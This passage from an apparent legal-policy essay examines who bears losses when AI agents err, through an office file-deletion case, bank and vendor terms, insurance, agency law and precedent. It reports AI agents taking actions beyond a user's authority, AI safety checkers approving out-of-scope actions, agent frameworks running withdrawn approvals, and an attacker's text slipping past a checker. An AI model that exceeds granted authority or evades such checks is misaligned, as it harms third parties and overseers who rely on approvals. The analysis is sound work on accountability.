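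### What the vendor's contract leaves to the customer

If the employer reimburses the contractor and then tries to recover the money from the vendor, its contract with the vendor will matter more than the directive. AI vendors generally supply their services "as is", promise little about accuracy, and limit their liability.

In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms excluded liability for indirect losses and lost data, and capped most other claims at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. An employer that had paid $12,000 in that time could recover at most $12,000 of a $20,000 data loss, and might recover nothing because the terms excluded lost data. OpenAI's consumer terms from the same period capped liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Both companies promised to defend business customers against certain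 copyright claims, but those promises do not cover an agent's mistakes.

The vendor can argue for these limits because it can't see what is in the customer's folders or whether backups exist, and because a subscription price that covered every possible loss would be much higher. But the customer can't inspect the checker or choose its miss rate. Contracts that give the whole loss to the customer remove one of the vendor's reasons to reduce that rate.

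Courts don't enforce every such clause. In the UK, a business that limits its liability for negligence in standard terms usually has to show that the limit is reasonable. American courts are more willing to enforce caps between companies, with exceptions such as gross negligence in many states. Under the Product Liability Directive, a producer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, but this rule doesn't apply to losses the directive doesn't cover. The employer's contract also doesn't ordinarily bind the contractor, who never agreed to it.

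### Banks and their customers' agents

Banks have applied the same approach to agents they neither make nor sell. In June 2026, American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* listed as an open question who absorbs the loss when an agent makes a mistake. By late November, several large American banks had settled that question in their own favour.

Citi (2026) added a section on outside AI agents to its online user agreement that month. Citi cautions customers against using these agents, and if a customer gives one access anyway, it treats everything the agent does as authorized by the customer, even if the action conflicts with the customer's instructions. The customer is responsible for requests the agent misreads and for actions that exceed the authority they gave, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". If someone else gets the login from the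 agent, Citi treats that person's actions as authorized too. The section doesn't apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

According to a TechCrunch report relayed in *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), other banks have said they would not reverse transactions that automated assistants had started, even if they were mistakes. PNC changed its terms and Citizens emailed customers a warning in the same week, after JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October.

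Citi's section settles the problem in the office case by contract. The bank doesn't have to ask what the customer meant, even if a payment exceeds it. The customer may also have trouble disputing the facts. Citi's agreement makes the bank's records of online activity conclusive unless there is substantial evidence against them, and a March version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) makes the bank's records of instructions binding unless they contain an obvious error.

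#### What payment law allows

For personal accounts in the US, a bank's terms are subject to the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E. A customer's share of the loss from an unauthorized transfer is usually at most $50 if they report a stolen card or login within two business days of learning of the theft, and $500 if they take longer. Their share can be unlimited if they don't report a transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it.

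These limits don't protect a customer who gave the spender access. Backbase's *AI in banking* gives the example of someone who lends a friend their payment cards to buy a sandwich, and the friend buys a Tesla. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, the customer is fully liable if the person they gave access to exceeds the authority given, until the customer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized.

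| Event | Citi's terms | Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a request and overpays | The customer is responsible, unless the law provides otherwise | Probably the customer's loss |
| A thief steals the login from the agent's provider and makes a payment | The payment counts as authorized | Probably unauthorized, with the customer's loss limited |
| Either event on a business account | The business is responsible | Does not apply |

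Citi's terms therefore probably add little to existing law when an agent misreads a request. It is uncertain whether an agent counts as a "person" who was given access, but the customer may bear the loss either way, because if the agent is only a tool, the customer made the transfer.

The sentence on leaked logins is more doubtful. The customer gave the login to the agent's provider, not to the thief. The Act forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, and in 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that banks could not rely on terms removing protection from customers who had shared their account details. Citi's sentence on leaks lacks the exception for applicable law that appears in its sentence on agents' mistakes, but a court could still strike down or narrow the leak term. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026)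 reported on 8 December that California was examining whether the banks were shifting these losses unfairly.

A business has less protection because Regulation E covers only accounts used mainly for personal or household purposes. Under the commercial rules for wire transfers, a business can generally be left with the loss from an unauthorized payment if the bank acted in good faith and followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure. In Citi's agreement, customers acknowledge that the bank's procedures meet that standard.

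The banks have reasonable security concerns, since they can't see what a customer told an agent or how the agent's provider stores passwords. They also have a commercial interest in restricting agents. American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to products that pay more (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Citi exempts its own tools, which gives customers another reason to choose its agent over a rival's.

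#### Authorized, delivered and wrong

Card payments raise a related problem even without theft. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that books a family holiday within a $5,000 budget but picks the wrong weekend and a hotel far from the beach. The customer authorized the spending, and the merchants delivered what the agent ordered. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, its payment service, preserve the usual card dispute rights, but Wagman argues that these don't make clear who should pay for the agent's poor choices.

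Wagman suggests giving the loss to whichever party can prevent it most cheaply. When the card industry introduced chip cards, it similarly made the party that had not adopted the technology bear certain counterfeit losses. In the office case, this principle would not always put the loss on the same party. The employee could have added "only mine" in a second, the employer could have kept a backup, and the vendor could have had its checker prompt the employee to specify whose files they meant. The vendor's fix would protect every customer at once, which is a reason to put the loss on the vendor if the prompt doesn't appear too often.

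### What insurers cover

An employer that can't pass the loss to the vendor may try to insure against it. Its general liability policy is unlikely to help, because the standard American form covers damage to tangible property and treats electronic data as intangible. Cyber insurance often pays to restore data after an attack, and some policies also cover accidental deletion. In the office case nobody broke in, so coverage would depend on whether the policy includes mistakes by authorized users and whether the insurer counts the agent's command as such a mistake.

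Some insurers have been adding explicit AI exclusions. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's proposed wording covered any actual or alleged use of AI. Under that wording, an insurer could refuse a claim it would have paid if a person had typed the same command.

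Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market. Armilla's chief executive said the policy could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy suits a checker that gets worse, but it would not necessarily pay for a miss by a checker that is as accurate as when the policy began. The employer would need cover for the loss itself.

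To price that cover, an insurer needs to know the checker's miss rate on the employer's own work, the usual size of a loss and whether backups exist. It could charge less to an employer that reviews a sample of its checker's approvals or bars permanent deletion. After paying a claim, the insurer can usually take over the employer's rights against the vendor, but the same liability cap limits what it can recover.

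### One checker at thousands of firms

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, because the total is then easier to predict. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $20,000 loss. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, totaling $2 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims will fall between about 80 and 120 in most years.

If every firm uses the same checker, one faulty update could affect all of them on the same day. If each of *n* firms has a probability *p* of a claim, and claims at any two firms have a correlation ρ, the variance in the number of claims is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, is the square root of the variance.

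| Correlation between two firms | Expected claims | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

A correlation of 0.01 makes the typical swing ten times larger. At a correlation of 1, the insurer has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims totaling $200 million in the other. The average loss is the same in every row, but when losses are correlated the insurer has to hold far more capital and charge for it. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a failure by an AI agent that caused 10,000 losses at once.

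Software has already caused losses of this kind. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day.

The deletion of the colleague's files, by contrast, depended on one vague request and one shared folder. Thousands of such mistakes would be spread over the year, so an insurer could price them fairly easily. The correlated risk comes from what customers share. A vendor might replace the model or reword its instructions and raise the miss rate for every customer, or an attacker might find a text that gets past one customer's checker and use it on the rest.

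Firms could reduce the correlation by using different checkers, but models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, as the two AI judges in Chenglin Yang's experiment often did. Insurers can also cap the total they pay for any one event. That keeps the insurer solvent, but a firm would recover only part of its loss if the checker failed at thousands of other firms at once.

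## Does an earlier approval or ruling count as precedent?

Suppose that a month after the loss, another employee asks an agent to clear out old files, and the log contains the checker's approval of an almost identical command. The first deletion could set a precedent in three senses. The employee might treat the earlier approval as permission for the new deletion. The employer might treat it as a past decision to follow in similar cases. If the contractor had sued over the first deletion, the court's ruling might bind other courts.

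### When past approvals give permission

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for another, called the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), courts can infer authority from the parties' conduct, the agent's position or custom. DeMott's *Ratification* quotes a Restatement comment that it matters whether the principal knew of similar earlier acts and acquiesced in them.

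Software is not an agent in this legal sense, so courts would have to apply these rules to AI by analogy. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that a user might give an AI agent implied authority by repeatedly letting it do a type of task without intervening.

If an employee watches an agent delete their old test files every Friday and never objects, their silence could count as permission for the next Friday. A run of approvals by an AI checker is weaker evidence of permission, because the employee may never have seen the actions and can't tacitly agree to something they don't know about. Even if the employee knew about ten deletions of their own files, that is little evidence that the eleventh may include a colleague's.

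Outsiders get more protection through apparent authority, which exists if an outsider reasonably believes that an agent is authorized and the belief comes from the principal's own words or conduct. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction, adds that apparent agency can never arise solely from what the supposed agent does. Suppose an employer's AI agent orders software licences every month, and the employer pays the first six invoices but refuses to pay the seventh. The supplier can point to the six payments, but not to the checker's approvals, which it never saw. Even after the employer withdraws the agent's permission, the supplier may also be able to rely on the old pattern until it has reason to know of the change.

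The supplier might also use the parties' history to interpret their contract. The New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* reproduces New York's version of this rule in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for commercial transactions. A course of dealing is conduct in earlier transactions that gives the parties a common basis for understanding a new one. A course of performance is repeated conduct under one contract that the other side knew about and accepted without objecting. Express terms prevail if they conflict with either. If the contract requires a manager's signature on large orders, six unsigned orders don't cancel that term, though they may help show that the employer waived it.

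A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* requires a conscious decision with full knowledge of the relevant events. DeMott adds that the approval must specify the conduct it covers, so a manager who clicked "accept all" on a month of log entries would probably not ratify any of the logged acts. American courts also use ratification to hold principals liable for wrongful acts, so an employer that learned exactly what had happened to the contractor's files and then endorsed the deletion could make its own legal position worse.

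### Does an approval survive what happens next?

Under the Restatement, actual authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu et al., 2026) tested whether agents and the software around them keep to a person's decision as work passes from one step to the next.

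In 100 customer-service cases, three models each received an approval in one run and a rejection in another. They finished the approved work in 293 of 300 runs and carried out none of the rejected actions. In another test, the conversation contained an older, broader consent followed by a final refusal, and the models followed the refusal every time.

The surrounding software caused more trouble.

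| Software | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Approving two cancellations in one combined reply | Only one went ahead, in all three tasks with each model |
| CrewAI | Resuming paused work after an approval | 336 of 672 approved actions never ran |
| Agno | Approving a transfer only if a reserve remained, then letting another payment reduce the balance | The transfer ran anyway in all four trials with each model |
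| Agno | Withdrawing an approved transfer and approving a different one | The old transfer ran in all four trials with each model |
| n8n | Rejecting an action in 59 public workflows | Four workflows carried it out |

Agno acted on approvals that had expired or that the user had tried to withdraw. Three of the four faulty n8n workflows never checked whether the person had approved or rejected the action, and the fourth recorded the rejection as an approval. Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to expose faults, so these counts don't measure how often systems fail in ordinary use.

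The models in this study also had an explicit final decision to follow. In auto mode, the user often hasn't ruled on the new action. The checker may rely on an earlier approval of something similar, although Anthropic says "one approval isn't a pattern".

### What makes a past decision worth following?

Courts follow earlier decisions even when nobody has given permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists five parts of a typical common-law judgment: the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, the ruling on that question, and the result. Later courts follow the ruling. Most cases set no precedent because the parties disagree only about the facts. *Stare Decisis and the Rule of Law*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that judges must base their decisions on general norms and not leave them as "freestanding particulars".

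A later court can distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the facts differ in a relevant way. The new ruling must keep the conditions of the old one, add at least one more, and still produce the old result on the old facts. Some courts can also overrule a precedent they consider wrong, but a lower court can't overrule a higher one.

An AI checker's logged verdict has only some of the parts of a precedent. The log contains the result and, if the employer kept the full input, the facts as the checker received them. But an approval from auto mode's first stage includes no reasoning, so nobody can tell whether it meant that clean-up requests cover everything in a folder or only that old test output is harmless. The second stage gives written reasons, though they may not describe what led to the verdict. A human approver's click without a stated reason is no better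 as a precedent, but someone can ask the approver what they meant and decide whether to adopt that reason.

A past decision can also be mere evidence of the right answer, if whoever made it was reliable. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's checker allowed 63% of authorised actions and 54% of out-of-scope ones on the original requests. If an action had a 50% chance of being authorised, learning that the checker had allowed it would raise that chance only to about 54%.

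Verdicts recorded without reasons become even less useful after a model update. The new model may interpret the same instructions differently, and a list of "allow" verdicts doesn't show which interpretation the old model used. A judge's successor, by contrast, can read the old judgments and apply their reasoning. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model's training data to a judge's precedents, because both supply patterns for dealing with new cases. But a checker's verdict influences later checks only if someone puts it into the model's training data or input.

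### How differently models read the same rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five openly available models judged whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

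The researchers then tried two remedies borrowed from law. They told all five models to use the same method of interpretation, such as keeping to a rule's literal words or following its purpose. This generally reduced disagreement on the five rules that had produced the most, though not every method worked for every rule.

The researchers also reworded rules. For this test, one model judged each reply under twelve methods of interpretation, and the researchers scored how much its verdicts split, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for an even split. One rule required replies to "respect" everyone's privacy, property and certain other rights. Changing this to a duty not to "infringe upon" those rights cut the average score from 0.345 to 0.096. The new wording arguably demands less, although most people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

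A verdict can be wrong even when different models, or repeated runs of the same model, agree on it. The study also used chat replies, and its models are now old. Still, it gives employers good reason to recheck their rules whenever the checker's model changes. Courts limit such differences through appeals and the duty to follow earlier rulings, but He and colleagues point out that the usual methods of training models on written principles have no equivalent.

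Examples can also clarify a rule. In *Case Repositories*, Feng and colleagues (2023) propose collecting cases with the help of experts, the public and language models, to guide AI behaviour alongside general principles. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) have a person or model retrieve past cases, choose the ones that apply, and use them to reach a judgment. Beno's tests of policy checks support giving models examples as well as definitions. An employer that gives a model past cases should use ones a person has reviewed, because unreviewed approvals would pass on the checker's mistakes.

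### Turning the lost files into a rule

In the office case, a manager with authority over the shared folder could start by reviewing the approval and writing a short decision.

| Part | What the manager might write |
|---|---|
| Facts | An employee asked an agent to delete stale files from a shared folder without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files too, and no backup existed. |
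| Question | Does such a request cover other people's files? |
| Reasons | The employee can't give up a colleague's work on the colleague's behalf, and nobody can undo the deletion. |
| Ruling | A request to delete files permanently covers only the requester's own files, unless the owner of the others has agreed. |
| Result | The checker should have blocked the command. |

The manager has to choose how general to make the ruling. Lawyers have the same difficulty with a well-known case about a decomposing snail in a bottle of ginger beer, which could be a precedent about drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can injure someone. A rule about test files would not protect a colleague's spreadsheets, while a rule against changing anything a colleague created could stop agents from editing shared documents. The manager's reasons concern permanent loss, so the ruling should cover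 permanent deletion.

Someone then has to put the ruling where the system will apply it. A policy engine can enforce it if the file server supplies the owners' names. Otherwise, the employer can add it to the checker's block rules. Anthropic recommends editing the default list of rules rather than starting from scratch. Because the checker may not have access to a file's ownership information, the rule should block permanent deletions when ownership is unclear.

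The rule also needs a named owner who can make exceptions or repeal it. Suppose an employee leaves and a manager takes over their files. The rule's owner could add that a clean-up may include a former employee's files if the person now responsible for them agrees. This exception wouldn't change the result in the office case, because the colleague there hadn't left. Users can lift many of auto mode's blocks in conversation, so an employer that wants only the rule's owner to make exceptions should enforce the rule outside the checker.

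Finally, the employer should test the checker on saved cases, including the lost files, other mistakes and some deletions it was right to allow. A person must review each case to determine the correct answer, because the checker's original verdict may be wrong. Each case also needs repeated runs. If the checker blocks the colleague's deletion in all 20 runs, the true chance that it would allow the deletion could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Sixty blocks in 60 runs would lower that limit to about 5%. The employer should repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change, and send such deletions to a person if the new version fails.

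### How much force do the existing rulings have?

None of the court rulings discussed so far concerned an AI checker, and they differ in whom they bind.

| Ruling | Who decided, and at what stage | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | A Canadian small-claims tribunal, in a final decision | Only the parties |
| *Mobley v. Workday* (2024 and 2025) | A US trial court, in preliminary rulings | Only the parties, and the judge could still revise them |
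| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) | A US appeals court, reviewing a temporary order | District courts in the Ninth Circuit, on the meaning of "access" |
| *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) | Singapore's highest court, in a final decision | Lower courts in Singapore |
| *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) | The EU's Court of Justice, interpreting the GDPR | National courts in the EU, on Article 22 |

The rulings with the most legal force, such as those on trading programs and credit scores, are a poor fit for the office case. *Moffatt*, which concerns a company's responsibility for its chatbot, is closer, but no other court or tribunal has to follow it.

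The Amazon case shows how quickly a preliminary ruling can lose its value. In June, Frankfurt Kurnit cited the trial court's order against Perplexity when it called American anti-hacking law one of the most significant near-term constraints on AI agents. By August, the Ninth Circuit had vacated that order, as Law360 reported in *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concluded that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. That conclusion is too broad, because the August ruling was also preliminary and doesn't bind courts in other circuits.

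### What would a first binding case need?

Many disputes never reach a court that can set a precedent. If the contractor and the employer settle, no judge decides the legal question, and the terms are often confidential. An arbitrator, a private decision-maker chosen under the parties' contract, decides the dispute, but the decision binds only those parties and usually stays private. American courts generally can't overturn it just because the arbitrator made a legal mistake, so an appeals court seldom rules on the legal question.

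A vendor can also influence which disputes produce rulings. The American legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that a party involved in many similar cases can settle the ones it expects to lose and fight the ones likely to produce a favourable rule. A vendor with thousands of customers can do this, and a contractor who has lost one folder has more reason to accept a settlement.

The office case would be a poor test case even if the parties didn't settle. The loss is small and consists of data, which a court may not treat as property. A judge could also decide the case on the missing backup without considering the checker.

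Suppose instead that a laboratory asks an agent to switch off unused freezers in a shared building. The agent proposes switching off one that holds a neighbouring company's samples, the checker approves, and the samples spoil. The neighbour has lost physical property, and it has no contract with the laboratory or the vendor that would limit its claim or require arbitration. The checker's saved input includes the neighbour's name from the freezer's label. Both sides agree that the samples would have survived if the checker had blocked the action.

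A trial might still set no precedent, because in the US a jury usually decides whether someone was careless, and its verdict binds no other court. An appeals court could set one by deciding a question of law, such as whether the vendor owes a duty of care to strangers whose property its checker puts at risk. For that to happen, the losing side would have to appeal instead of settling. The court's answer would also have to be necessary to the result, because later courts need not follow remarks made in passing. If the ruling depended on that model's error rate, a later court could decline to follow it once the vendor had replaced the model, because the facts would be different. That would be harder if the ruling depended on the laboratory's choice to let a model approve something that could destroy a neighbour's property.
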